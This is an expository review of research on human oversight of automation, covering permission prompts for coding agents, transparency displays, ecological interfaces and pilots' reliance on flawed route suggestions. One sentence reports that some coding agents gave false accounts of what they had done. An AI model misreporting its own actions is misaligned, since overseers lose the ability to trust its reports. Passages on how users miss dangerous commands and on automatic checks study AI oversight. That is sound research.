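Even a correct preview helps only if someone reads it. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic also tested whether people notice dangerous commands. It paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and, in each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped only 13.6% of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

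Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, which suggests that they read at least some requests. Plans may be easier to judge than commands, or people may have stronger opinions about plans.

Reviewing code carefully doesn't seem to stop developers from approving agents' actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, not significantly less than the 67% of other developers. Developers who inspected diffs approved actions without close review less often for four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands. A diff may help by giving developers something concrete to check, but cautious developers may also be more likely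 to inspect diffs.

One remedy is to ask the user for permission less often. YoloFS doesn't ask before making changes inside the project, because the user can still discard them. On 112 routine tasks, it interrupted the user 0.4 times per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, and the success rates were about the same. Anthropic went further and in August 2026 began to replace most permission prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the company's experiment. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

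The automatic check did far better than the testers, but the testers saw only the text of each command. The experiment does not show whether they would have caught more with a preview of each command's effects, or whether they would have kept reading previews after seeing fifty of them. Saving all the changes for one review at the end avoids interrupting the user but can leave them with too much to read. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code their agents produced.

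## Showing the automation's reasoning, intentions and limits

Unlike a preview, which shows what an action would do to the work, transparency shows the automation itself. It might reveal, for instance, that a planner is relying on a three-hour-old weather forecast.

Human-factors researchers use "transparency" to mean exposing an automated system's workings, but engineers in some other fields use it to mean hiding them, so that someone steering a remote robot, for example, feels in direct contact with the task. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, call these meanings "seeing-into" and "seeing-through". They describe the flight-control software involved in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a seeing-through design because its developers meant it to work unnoticed.

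### A model with three levels

The best-known model of seeing-into transparency comes from *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report by Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014). The model builds on Mica Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, which are perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. It has three levels of its own, which specify what an interface should show about an agent (software that chooses its own actions). Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it considered. Level 3 covers the outcomes it predicts, the chance of success and the uncertainty in those predictions.

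Suppose a planner recommends that an airliner divert to airport B, although airport A is nearer. The figures below are illustrative.

| Level | What the display might show | What the pilot could check it against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 tonnes of fuel on board; the goal is to land with at least 2.0; fly to B | The fuel gauges |
| 2 | The crosswind at A is above the aircraft's limit; B's runway is 2,600 metres long and the aircraft needs 1,900 | The latest weather reports and runway notices |
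| 3 | Landing in 35 minutes with 2.2 tonnes left, or between 1.9 and 2.4 depending on the wind | The wind the aircraft is meeting now |

The range at level 3 lets the pilot see that the flight might miss its fuel goal, which the single figure of 2.2 tonnes would not show. In Endsley's account each level builds on the one before, but Chen and colleagues do not think an operator always needs all three levels of transparency. An operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome.

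An interface can show Level 2 information graphically instead of in a block of text. Chen and colleagues describe a map that Kilgore and Voshell proposed for choosing which unmanned vehicle to send to a target. Vehicles that can arrive sooner have larger icons, and vehicles whose equipment better suits the task have more solid ones. An operator who wonders why the software passed over the closest vehicle can see from the vehicle's faint icon that it lacks the right equipment.

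In the model, transparency is meant to help operators trust automation as much as its reliability warrants, so a clear view of an unreliable planner should lower their trust. Operators can err by accepting a bad recommendation or by rejecting a good one. A display that simply made them more willing to accept recommendations would reduce the second error but increase the first. An experiment therefore has to include some bad recommendations and count both errors.

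Designers disagree about what belongs at each level. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) also has three levels based on Endsley's, but it puts the agent's goals at level 2 and its planned actions at level 3, whereas Chen and colleagues put both at level 1. Two experiments on "level 2 transparency" may therefore have tested quite different displays.

### Choosing plans for several unmanned vehicles

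*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) reports one of the most favourable results. Participants directed a mixed team of unmanned vehicles, and software offered them a first-choice and a second-choice plan for each mission. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight missions, the software was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report, so someone who always followed it would have been right 62.5% of the time.

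As transparency increased, participants performed better and rated the software more trustworthy and easier to use. Their workload and response times did not rise, which is encouraging because Chen and colleagues had expected extra information to require some effort from the operator. Skraaning and colleagues are more cautious about the trust result, which they say appeared only in particular blocks of the data.

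The software made errors because its planning left out facts that the participants could take into account. Seeing which facts the software had used could help them notice the missing ones, which may partly explain the gain in performance. The experiment could not show whether transparency helps when the operator has no information beyond what the planner uses.

### Choosing routes for a convoy

Julia Wright ran two experiments on the effects of software giving more of its reasoning, first reported in a 2016 dissertation. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives the full results. Each experiment had 60 participants, mostly young adults, in three groups of 20. Each participant supervised a convoy of three vehicles moving through a simulated city while watching camera feeds for threats and answering a commander's questions.

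Hazards such as fog or heavy traffic appeared as icons on a map. An agent called RoboLeader then recommended a detour, which the participant accepted or rejected. RoboLeader made 18 recommendations over three missions, six of which were wrong. The participant could detect a wrong recommendation from the commander's messages, for example if the commander reported that a hazard on the original road had cleared.

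One group saw only RoboLeader's recommendation, a second also saw the reason for it, and a third saw the recommendation, the reason and the age of the information behind it, such as one, four or six hours. All of this belongs to level 2 of the model, because RoboLeader offered no predictions. In the first experiment, the map showed hazards only on the convoy's current route. In the second, it also showed hazards on the detour, and RoboLeader's longer reasons covered every hazard on both routes and the weight RoboLeader gave each one.

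| What RoboLeader showed | First experiment: bad advice accepted (of 6) | First experiment: correct choices (of 18) | Second experiment: bad advice accepted (of 6) | Second experiment: correct choices (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.25 | 14.1 | 1.00 | 13.2 |
| With the reason | 1.14 | 15.7 | 0.90 | 13.3 |
| With the reason and its age | 2.65 | 14.7 | 1.50 | 13.4 |

In the first experiment, people who saw only the recommendation accepted more than half of the bad advice. Those who also saw the reason accepted about a fifth, a significant difference. A participant who read that the detour was to avoid fog, and had just heard from the commander that the fog had cleared, could see that the advice was out of date. Without the reason, the participant had to work out which hazard RoboLeader was reacting to. Workload did not differ significantly among the groups.

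Adding the age of the information undid most of the improvement. Participants who saw it alongside the reason accepted 44% of the bad advice, significantly more than those who saw the reason alone. Wright and colleagues attributed this to ambiguity. A four-hour-old report of fog is probably out of date, but a report of a blocked road that old may still be accurate, and participants had to judge this while doing several other tasks.

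This result is awkward for the model, because Chen and colleagues recommend warning operators when a planner relies on an old weather report. It might help more if the display interpreted the information for the operator. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Rovira and others in which a display marked each source of information green, yellow or red according to its reliability, which depended partly on its age. When the task was demanding, performance fell less among people who saw these colours than among people who did not. The tasks differed, so the two experiments cannot show that colours would have helped Wright's third group, but they suggest that operators can use a reliability rating more easily than the raw data behind it.

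In the first experiment, the group that saw the reason alone made the best decisions but gave RoboLeader the lowest ratings for trust and usability, though for trust only the difference from the third group was significant. People rated the agent higher in the conditions where they let more of its mistakes through. A company that chose between these displays by asking users which they preferred would probably have chosen a worse one.

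### More information about the work

The second experiment is less well known but better shows the difference between seeing the automation's reasoning and seeing the task itself. Participants could see hazards on both routes, and they accepted only about one in six bad recommendations even when RoboLeader gave no reason. Adding the reason made no significant difference, nor did adding its age. A fuller view of the roads seems to have protected people from bad advice about as well as the reasons had in the first experiment.

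But total scores were lower than in the first experiment, because people also rejected more of the good advice. Judging by the totals, they turned down between three and four of the twelve good recommendations, compared with about one in the first experiment. Each of these rejections left the convoy on the worse road. They averaged just over 13 out of 18, and accepting everything would have scored 12, so a lot of checking improved their scores only slightly. Wright (2016), in *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, likewise reports that people with more information about their surroundings rejected more recommendations, whatever reasoning they saw.

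The comparison is limited because different people took part in the two experiments, and choosing between two hazardous roads is harder than deciding whether one road is safe. The results still show that counting how often people catch a machine's mistakes is not enough, because an operator who distrusts everything will catch them all.

### Automation in nuclear control rooms

Students in a simulated city may respond differently from highly trained professionals. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested licensed operating crews in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. In the first two experiments, displays showed the automation that controls individual components, including controllers, protection systems and interlocks, which block an action until a condition is met. These devices can change what the plant does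 without the crew realising why. Crews performed better with the displays that showed them.

In the third experiment, the automation took over carrying out procedures, and separate displays showed what it was doing. Transparency brought no comparable benefit. Skraaning and Jamieson therefore warn designers not to assume that transparency will help with software agents as it does with simple devices.

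The third experiment differed from the others in several ways at once, so it does not identify the reason. A designer can draw an interlock's single condition next to the valve it affects, but a crew following a procedure's many steps on a separate display must relate each one to the state of the plant. Planning software is more like the procedure system than the interlock, but it leaves the decision to the operator, and no crew in the third experiment chose whether to accept a plan.

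### How consistent the effects are

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) summarises a systematic review of transparency research by Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2024), together with related studies, and reports that transparency tends to improve situation awareness, performance and people's accuracy in deciding when to use automation. It describes the evidence as promising but incomplete, because some designs add to mental demands or help with one task but not another, and attempts to validate models of transparency have been inconclusive.

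In 2020, Skraaning and colleagues took a narrower look at tests of Chen and colleagues' model and were more critical, judging it premature to call the model validated. Performance improved as the model predicts in some tests but not in others. Effects on workload were mostly weak or not statistically significant. Several experiments did not report situation awareness, one found small improvements, and another found none. The tests also differed in the information they displayed for the same level of the model, even within the laboratory that created it.

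These two assessments are compatible. Showing operators something about the automation often helps, but the evidence does not support the claim that each added level helps further. The model is more useful as a checklist of what a designer might show than as a way to predict the effects of showing it.

Letting operators choose the level of transparency does not seem to solve the problem of how much to show. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that people used automation more accurately when it was more transparent, but those who could choose the level did no better than those with a fixed one.

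More detail can also make a system harder to understand. Roundtree, Cody and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions*, studied one person supervising four groups of 200 simulated drones as each group chose a new site. In an earlier evaluation, performance was better with a display that summarised each group than with one that showed every drone, and the summary display also narrowed the gap between operators of differing ability. In their own analysis, the researchers compared combinations of display and decision algorithm and found that no single combination was the most transparent.

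### Stating confidence

An interface can also reveal a planner's limits by showing a confidence level with each recommendation, such as "80% confident". The number helps an operator decide what to check only if it tends to be lower when the recommendation is wrong. Suppose a planner is right 80 times out of 100. If it displays 80% every time, the figure is accurate but doesn't help the operator find the 20 mistakes. Suppose it instead displays 95% on 75 of the recommendations and 35% on the other 25, and both figures are accurate. The planner is still right 80 times out of 100, but about 16 of the 20 mistakes will be among the 25 marked 35%, so the operator knows which recommendations to check first.

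Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested two kinds of information about an imperfect decision aid for avoiding collisions between ships. In one experiment, they told some participants beforehand which features of the situation the aid used. Those participants followed its advice more and performed better. In the other, the aid displayed its confidence beside each recommendation, which brought no benefit.

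The task was a simplified simulation, so the result does not establish how professionals would use confidence figures from a current AI system. It is consistent with some older work, including an air traffic control study by Bass and others (2013) that Chen and colleagues report. In that study, marking the uncertainty around an aircraft's speed and heading helped people more than giving the automation's estimate of probability, even when the logic behind the estimate was included. A controller cannot tell from a single percentage which quantity is uncertain or what to look at next.

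People also misread probabilities near certainty. A rise from 95% to 99% looks slight, but it means the planner fails one time in a hundred instead of one in twenty. Chen and colleagues suggest using ranges or graphics where possible and training operators to interpret extreme values. They also advise showing military operators the chance of success instead of failure, because people take more risks when a choice is described in terms of losses. This advice is debatable, since the wording then influences a decision the operator is supposed to make.

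### Whether an explanation is enough

One argument for transparency is that it lets an operator follow a planner's reasoning and find some of its mistakes. If the planner in the diversion example compared the crosswind with the limit for another type of aircraft, a pilot reading the explanation could notice the error.

An explanation helps much less when the reasoning is sound but one of the facts is false. Suppose half of the runway at airport B closed this morning and the planner's database still has the old length. The display will show 2,600 metres available and 1,900 needed, which accurately explains why the planner chose B. The predicted landing and the stated confidence depend on the same length, so all three levels of the model will look reassuring. A planner can display the uncertainties its designers built in, such as changes in the wind, but it cannot warn of a closure missing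 from its database.

This assumes that the account is faithful. In some of the failures that Zhong and colleagues collected, coding agents gave false accounts of what they had done, and in those cases even the displayed reasoning would be unreliable.

Defenders of transparency can reply that operators can read the explanation alongside other information. If the current runway notice appears beside the planner's reasoning, the pilot sees 1,300 metres next to 2,600 and knows that the recommendation is wrong. The explanation is useful because it shows that the plan depends on the runway. Without it, the pilot would have to guess which notices mattered. Chen and colleagues similarly say that operators need accurate information about the state of the system to check a planner's assumptions.

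The experiments support this reply better than they support explanation alone. Mercado and colleagues designed the planner's errors around outside information relevant to the choice of plan. In Wright's first experiment, the commander's messages contradicted the reasons behind the bad advice. Transparency helped in both experiments, but both gave people a way to discover that the planner was wrong about the world. In the Mars-landing experiment by Srivastava and colleagues, seeing the situation first also made people less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong.

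Independent information is only a partial solution. Participants in the Mars experiment still often followed the AI when it was wrong, and Wright's second experiment suggests that a fuller view of the work can make people reject good advice as well as bad. Checking advice against independent information also takes time, and a pilot with 35 minutes to landing can check one runway's length but probably not every fact the planner used.

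## When the display does not match the work

The time an operator needs to check a recommendation depends partly on the form of the display. Two displays can contain the same information, but people may be able to see the answer on one and have to calculate it from the other. Psychologists call this the representational effect. *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks* (Zhang and Norman, 1994) illustrates it with multiplication, where 73 × 27 is easier than LXXIII × XXVII although the numbers are the same.

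### One game in two forms

Two players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9, using each number only once. The first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. Suppose Ann holds 8 and 2, Ben holds 5, and it is Ben's turn. Taking 4 would lose him the game, though it looks promising because he could then win with 6. Ann will take the 6 herself, and she can then win with either 1 (8 + 6 + 1) or 7 (2 + 6 + 7). Ben can take only one of them. He has to do a lot of adding to see this coming.

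Now arrange the numbers in a magic square:

$$\begin{bmatrix} 8 & 1 & 6 \\ 3 & 5 & 7 \\ 4 & 9 & 2 \end{bmatrix}$$

Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other three numbers from 1 to 9 do. The game is therefore equivalent to noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), as *Game of Fifteen*, a University of Kentucky web page, proves. Ann has two opposite corners and Ben has the centre. If Ben takes a third corner, Ann blocks him by taking the fourth, which gives her two ways to win at once. Regular players recognise this trap. If he takes a side instead, he can force a draw. If software had recommended 4, a corner, Ben would be much more likely to notice the mistake on the square than in a list of numbers.

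Zhang (1993), in *The Interaction between Perceptual and Cognitive Processes in a Distributed Problem Solving*, tested 80 students on four versions of this game, 20 on each. One version showed circles joined by lines and another showed numbers. In the other two, each circle contained several small shapes or coloured dots, and a player won with three circles that shared a shape or colour. The computer always moved first and never lost, so the students' task was to get ten draws in a row within 50 games.

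Students with the line version succeeded significantly more often than those with any other version, and needed fewer games. The colour version came second. The shape version was no easier than the number version, although it displayed every winning combination and required no arithmetic. Zhang had predicted that shapes would be harder than colours because people can search a whole screen for a colour at once but have to look for a shape item by item.

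Even the best form of the game could prompt a bad move. In the line version, four lines meet at the centre, three at each corner and two at each side. Zhang expected students to prefer circles with more lines, and so to choose the centre first, which is correct, and then a corner, which is a losing move. Students who played this version did choose the centre first significantly more often than the other groups chose its equivalent.

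### Building the rules into the objects

In one experiment, Zhang and Norman had 18 students each solve three versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves three objects of different sizes among three places. The versions had the same rules and the same 27 possible positions. Students could move only one object at a time, take only the largest object from a place, and put an object only where it would be the largest.

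With oranges on plates, students had to memorise all three rules. With rings stacked on pegs, they could not reach a smaller ring without first removing the larger one above it, so they had to memorise only two. With stacked cups full of coffee, putting a smaller cup on a larger one would also spill the coffee, so they had to memorise only one.

Students solved the coffee version significantly faster than the oranges version, in fewer moves and with fewer errors. They also made significantly fewer errors with the rings than with the oranges, but the differences in time and moves were just short of significance. The rings and coffee versions did not differ significantly on any measure. No student broke a rule that was built into the objects.

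The form of the puzzle also affected how students solved it. An efficient strategy is to get the smallest object to its destination first, which leaves an easier puzzle with two objects. Students did this in 16 of 18 games with coffee, but in only 11 with oranges and 10 with rings. Zhang and Norman suggest that the cups made the strategy easier to discover.

A physical object can prevent a wrong move, whereas a display may only show that the move is wrong. Another of their experiments is closer to display design because its 36 students had to memorise all the rules in every version. The versions differed in whether size, colour or position on the table represented the order of the objects and the state of each one. Students were significantly faster and made fewer errors with position than with size or colour. Size was not significantly better than colour for showing order, although sizes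 have a natural order and the students had to memorise one for the colours. Memorising the order of only three colours was probably too easy to make a difference.

### The work, the display and the person

An operator looks at a screen to learn about something beyond it, such as a plant or a patient. Bennett and Flach (1992) point out in *Graphical Displays* that the work, not the display's visual features, defines the operator's tasks. An experiment might show that people read bars faster than dials without showing whether either one helps them run the plant.

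Bennett, Flach and Woods therefore treat a display's meaning as a relation among the work, the display and the person. *Configural and Pictorial Displays* (2013) describes the interface as a medium between a situation and someone's awareness of it. In *Interface Design* (2015), Flach, Bennett and colleagues, including Woods, call the approach "triadic".

A display can fail because it does not match the work or because people cannot easily perceive what it shows. Zhang's shapes matched the winning combinations exactly, but people could not pick them out easily. A large, bright dial is easy to see, but it is of little use if it shows a quantity that has little to do with the operator's goals.

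For the relation between display and work, Flach and Bennett (1992), in *Graphical Interfaces to Complex Systems*, propose that the geometry of a good graphic should reflect the constraints of the process it represents. One way to make this precise is to let $s$ be the actual state of the work and $p(s)$ the picture that the display draws in that state. Let $R$ be a relation that matters to the operator's goals, such as "as much water is entering the tank as leaving it". The display is well-aligned on $R$ if there is a visible relation $V$, such as "the line is vertical", for which

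$$R \text{ holds in } s \iff V \text{ holds in } p(s)$$

in every state that can occur. A well-aligned representation meets this condition for every relation that matters to the operator's goals. A misaligned one fails it for at least one of them, because $V$ is missing, appears when $R$ is false, or does not appear when $R$ is true. Where amounts matter, the visible differences should also be in proportion to the real ones. "Visible" rules out relations that the operator has to calculate, such as three numbers adding up to 15.

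Whether a display is well aligned depends on the user's goals, so a display that suits one job can be misaligned for another. An underground railway map that straightens the lines and evens out the distances makes it easy to work out where to change trains. But because the distances are distorted, a tourist who uses the map to decide whether to walk may turn down a five-minute walk or set out on an hour-long one.

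### Kinds of misalignment

A variable missing from the display makes different situations look the same. Suppose a hospital monitor shows that a patient's blood oxygen is 97% but not how much extra oxygen the patient is receiving. A healthy patient breathing ordinary air and a very ill one on a high flow of oxygen may have the same reading. If software recommends moving the patient to a ward with less supervision, a doctor who sees only this display cannot tell whether that is safe.

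A distorted scale shows the right variable but misrepresents its size. If two plans have a 92% and a 96% chance of success and the axis starts at 90%, the second bar is three times as tall as the first. The vertical speed needle at Strasbourg instead understated the rate, because it could not point beyond 2,000 feet a minute. Hajdukiewicz and Vicente deliberately distorted the water-tank graphics by scrambling their scales.

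A display can also group equipment in a way that hides the shared cause of a failure. A control panel might have all the pumps in one block, all the heaters in another and all the fans in a third, while one cable powers a pump, a heater and a fan. If the cable fails, one light goes out in each block, and the operator sees what look like three unrelated faults. Software might then recommend three separate repairs, which would seem reasonable from the panel. A panel grouped by power supply would show the three lights going out together, but it would make the pumps harder to compare.

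Designers can find these three faults by examining the display before anyone uses it. False data is different because even a perfectly designed display can show a wrong picture. If a sensor sticks, the display will keep showing a convincing graphic of a situation that no longer exists.

### What graphical form can achieve

Operators may need to see how several variables relate to one another or to read the exact value of one. Designers worried that a display suited to the first task would be bad for the second, because a striking overall shape might make its parts harder to read. Bennett and Flach reviewed the research on attention and the laboratory comparisons of display formats. They focused on configural displays, in which simple parts form a larger pattern, as the bars and the line do in the water-tank graphic.

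They concluded that the evidence did not rule out a single format that supports both tasks. This does not show that configural displays generally succeed at both. *Configural and Pictorial Displays* recommends them mainly for work governed by physical laws, such as process control, where there are stable relations to draw.

### Ecological displays with missing or failed sensors

Ecological displays are more vulnerable to sensor problems than ordinary ones because they show quantities such as mass balances, which the software has to derive from several measurements. If one of these measurements has no sensor, the software can often calculate the missing value from the others, but the display then has one less way to reveal errors.

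Suppose 3 kg of water a second flow into a tank and 4 kg flow out, so the tank loses 1 kg a second. The inflow sensor has stuck at 5. If the tank has its own outflow sensor, the display shows 5 coming in, 4 going out and a falling level, which is impossible, so the operator knows that something is wrong. Without an outflow sensor, the software calculates the outflow from the inflow and the level:

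$$\text{outflow} = 5 - (-1) = 6$$

The display now shows 5 coming in, 6 going out and a falling level. These readings are consistent, so the operator will conclude that demand has risen, when supply has actually dropped. The readings will always balance, because the software calculates one of them from the others.

Reising (1999), in *The Impact of Instrumentation Location and Reliability on the Performance of Operators*, tested an ecological display and a conventional diagram of the equipment on a simulated pasteurisation plant. Sensor failures did not seem to harm steady control with either display. The ecological display appeared to help with diagnosis when each derived quantity had dedicated sensors. When the software derived these quantities from sensors further away, the display still helped people detect faults and reason about them, but their diagnoses were less accurate. On average,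 neither display was better for diagnosis and control.

Reising and Sanderson (2004) compared ecological and conventional displays, each with a full and a minimal set of sensors. People diagnosed faults best with the ecological display and the full set. With the minimal set, performance fell more steeply with the ecological display than with the conventional one and ended slightly lower, though not significantly. Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017), in *Ecological interface design: supporting fault diagnosis of automated advice*, cite the full-set result as evidence that operators do not simply keep trusting ecological displays when the data is unreliable. The minimal-set result suggests that this protection depends on having measurements that can contradict one another.

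The layout of the data matters too. Borst and colleagues describe an experiment by Burns (2000), who varied how closely a display placed related items in space and time. People detected sensor failures fastest when the display did little to bring related items together, but they diagnosed the failures fastest and most accurately when it placed related items closest together. Burns noted that the most integrated display did not contain more data. Borst and colleagues also describe a study by Ham and Yoon (2001), who compared three ecological displays for a nuclear plant's cooling system. Operators performed significantly better with the one that explicitly linked the plant's processes to the physical laws they serve.

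### Judging faulty advice in air traffic control

In most of these studies, people controlled the plant themselves. Few experiments vary how well a display matches the work while software recommends an action. The experiment by Borst and colleagues is one of the closest to this design. It used a solution-space display, in which wedges mark unsafe speeds and headings.

The aircraft symbols on the radar screen came from ground radar, but the wedges were based on positions that the aircraft broadcast themselves. Field studies had found that these broadcasts could be wrong by up to 7.5 nautical miles. A wedge based on a wrong position no longer points towards its aircraft, and it may leave a gap that looks safe but would bring an aircraft sent through it too close to another. Software that uses the same broadcasts may recommend that gap. The recommendation will then match the wedges, and only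 the radar symbol will be inconsistent with them.

This mismatch is harder to see at a distance. If the error $\epsilon$ is at right angles to the line between the two aircraft and $d$ is their distance apart, the wedge is off by

$$\Delta\theta = \arctan\frac{\epsilon}{d}$$

A 7.5-mile error corresponds to an angle of about 21 degrees at 20 miles but under 9 degrees at 50. Borst and colleagues judged that people would not notice it beyond 50 miles.

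Sixteen students and staff from Delft University of Technology, none of them professional controllers, supervised simulated traffic with about 11 aircraft in the sector. All knew the display from earlier experiments or courses. In each run they received four pieces of advice and had 30 seconds to accept or reject each one, after which the software would carry it out anyway. Participants believed an algorithm generated the advice, but the experimenters had written it beforehand. In half of the measured runs, one aircraft reported a position 7.5 miles behind its true one, and three of the four pieces of advice were wrong.

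All participants had the solution-space display, and half also had a tool that linked the wedges to the aircraft. Clicking a wedge highlighted the aircraft it came from, and pointing at an aircraft highlighted its wedge. This should have made the mismatch easier to find, especially in complicated traffic where the wedges overlap.

| What the experimenters measured | Effect of the linking tool |
|---|---|
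| Identifying the faulty aircraft and explaining the error | Better in complex traffic (p = 0.046) |
| Rejecting wrong advice | No significant difference |
| Accepting correct advice | No significant difference |
| Time to respond | Slower in simple traffic with a fault (p = 0.046) |
| Workload | No significant difference |

The tool helped people explain what was wrong with the data but did not significantly improve their decisions about the advice. Participants in both groups often accepted wrong advice, and only three of the sixteen rejected all or nearly all of it. The one favourable result is also uncertain, because each group had only eight people and the experimenters ran many statistical tests.

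The rules of the simulation partly explain the gap between diagnosis and decisions. Participants could control an aircraft manually only after the software had given advice about it, whether they accepted or rejected that advice. Ten of the sixteen, including most of those with the linking tool, used the buttons mainly to gain control and then did what they thought best. The "Accept" button was also more conveniently placed. Participants could therefore accept advice without agreeing with it, and the experimenters concluded that acceptance was a poor measure of whether people had detected a fault. Participants gave 349 manual commands in all, when 256 would have been enough.

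Other participants noticed a mismatch but misunderstood it. They thought the reported position was off to one side, which would make the advice inefficient but not dangerous. They accepted the advice, tried to improve on it, and then had to make more corrections because the real error was still there.

Borst and colleagues see a dilemma in these results. A display that shows every workable action helps people judge a recommendation, but it also shows them alternatives they may prefer. Choosing an alternative may do little harm if it is just as safe. It does more harm when the software is coordinating many aircraft and each departure from the plan creates new conflicts.

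### Whether a good picture makes false data more convincing

Critics of ecological displays worry that operators will keep trusting them when the data is wrong, a concern that Borst and colleagues trace back to Vicente and Rasmussen themselves. One odd reading may stand out in a row of separate gauges, but a graphic that merges the readings into a single shape can hide which sensor each part came from. If the recommendation uses the same faulty data, the operator sees a clear picture that supports it and may trust it more than an instruction given without one.

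Defenders reply that a display that shows how variables relate can expose false data that separate gauges would conceal. A stuck inflow sensor looks like a working one on its own gauge, but on a relational display the operator can see that inflow, outflow and level no longer balance. Borst and colleagues list several comparisons in process control and aviation in which ecological displays did well despite such problems. The reply is convincing where the display has independent measurements, but it fails for the tank with no outflow sensor, because the false picture there is consistent.

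The air traffic experiment provides some evidence that people did not trust the picture blindly. Participants rated their agreement with each piece of advice before responding to it, and they agreed significantly less in the runs with a fault (p = 0.019). But everyone saw the same kind of picture, so the experiment cannot show whether a plain list of positions would have made them more sceptical.

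Designers can reduce the risk by showing where data comes from. A display could mark which values come from sensors and which the software has calculated, so the operator would know that the tank's outflow is not an independent check. An air traffic display could draw each aircraft's radar position and broadcast position as two symbols joined by a line. The controller would then see a 7.5-mile error as a gap on the map instead of having to infer it from the angle of a wedge.

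## When the recommendation is wrong

Even with a display that matches the work, an operator will sometimes receive a bad recommendation. Following it is over-reliance, while rejecting or ignoring a good one is under-reliance. Reducing one error can increase the other, as Wright's second convoy experiment showed. Researchers were already studying how people work with fallible advice in the 1980s. In *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987) studied technicians using an expert system, a program that gives advice from stored specialist knowledge.

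### A wrong goal or a wrong model

A planner can give bad advice while its software works exactly as designed. Suppose it recommends the action $a$ that maximises

$$U_P(a, m)$$

where $m$ is its model of the situation and $U_P$ is the value it gives to the results. The operator wants the action that maximises $U_O(a, s)$, where $s$ is the actual situation and $U_O$ reflects the goals of the work. The recommendation may be bad because $U_P$ differs from $U_O$ (a wrong goal) or because $m$ differs from $s$ (a wrong model).

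Suppose a storm lies ahead of an airliner. A route close to the storm burns 10 tonnes of fuel and a wider one burns 10.5, so a planner that minimises fuel recommends the close route. If the airline would rather burn the extra half tonne than give its passengers a rough ride, the planner has the wrong goal. The pilot can correct this by adding a limit on turbulence, if the planner accepts one.

The planner may instead have the right goal but treat the weather forecast as certain. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the storm will spread across the close route and force a detour that burns another 4 tonnes of fuel. The expected fuel use on that route is 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 10.8 tonnes, so the wider route is better even by the planner's own measure. The wider route is better whenever the chance of a detour exceeds 12.5%.

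The pilot can detect the wrong goal only by seeing the consequences that the planner ignored, such as turbulence. Detecting the wrong model requires information from outside the model, such as how far storms like this usually stray from the forecast. In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) recommend showing the data the automation uses alongside the other data available, and its priorities alongside the alternatives, because automation cannot reliably detect such mismatches itself.

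Engineers call software brittle if it works well in the situations its designers foresaw but fails in others. The usual safeguard is to have a person make the final decision. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, tested this safeguard with 30 airline pilots and 27 dispatchers, the airline staff who help plan and manage flights. They found that seeing a recommendation while still working on the problem could change how a person assessed the situation and evaluated the alternatives. This influence makes the person's final decision a weaker check on the software.

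### Three tools for rerouting a flight

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) report the pilots' results in detail in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*. The pilots came from eight major airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each thought aloud while working through the same four cases, in which bad weather blocked the planned route.

Ten pilots had a sketching tool. They built a route by clicking waypoints on a weather map, and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes. Ten others could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask for the shortest route within them. The last ten had both functions, and the computer automatically suggested a route at the start of each case.

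The third case was a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio through scattered thunderstorms. The researchers chose it because the computer's automatic suggestion was poor. The software did not account for uncertainty in the forecast, so it suggested an eastern route between two severe storms that could have grown together. A route further west was clearly better, but the computer would suggest one only if the pilot relaxed the limits to allow light turbulence and precipitation.

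| Tool | Chose the poor eastern route | Worked out routes in more than one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching only | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Sketching and limits | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Sketching, limits and automatic suggestion | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a report by Smith, McCoy and colleagues on the same experiment, states that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The groups were too small to support that claim. Comparing four pilots out of ten with one out of ten gives a p-value of about 0.30 on Fisher's exact test, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The pilots' comments and actions are better evidence than the count because they show how a suggestion can lead an expert to a bad choice.

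### How a suggestion narrows the search

Nine of the ten pilots who received the automatic suggestion worked out routes in more than one direction rather than accepting it blindly. But several of them rejected the western route only because of moderate turbulence at some altitudes late in the flight. They saw no other plausible route, so they went back to the computer's eastern one without asking what would happen if the forecast was wrong. At least one pilot who chose the eastern route said afterwards that he preferred the western one.

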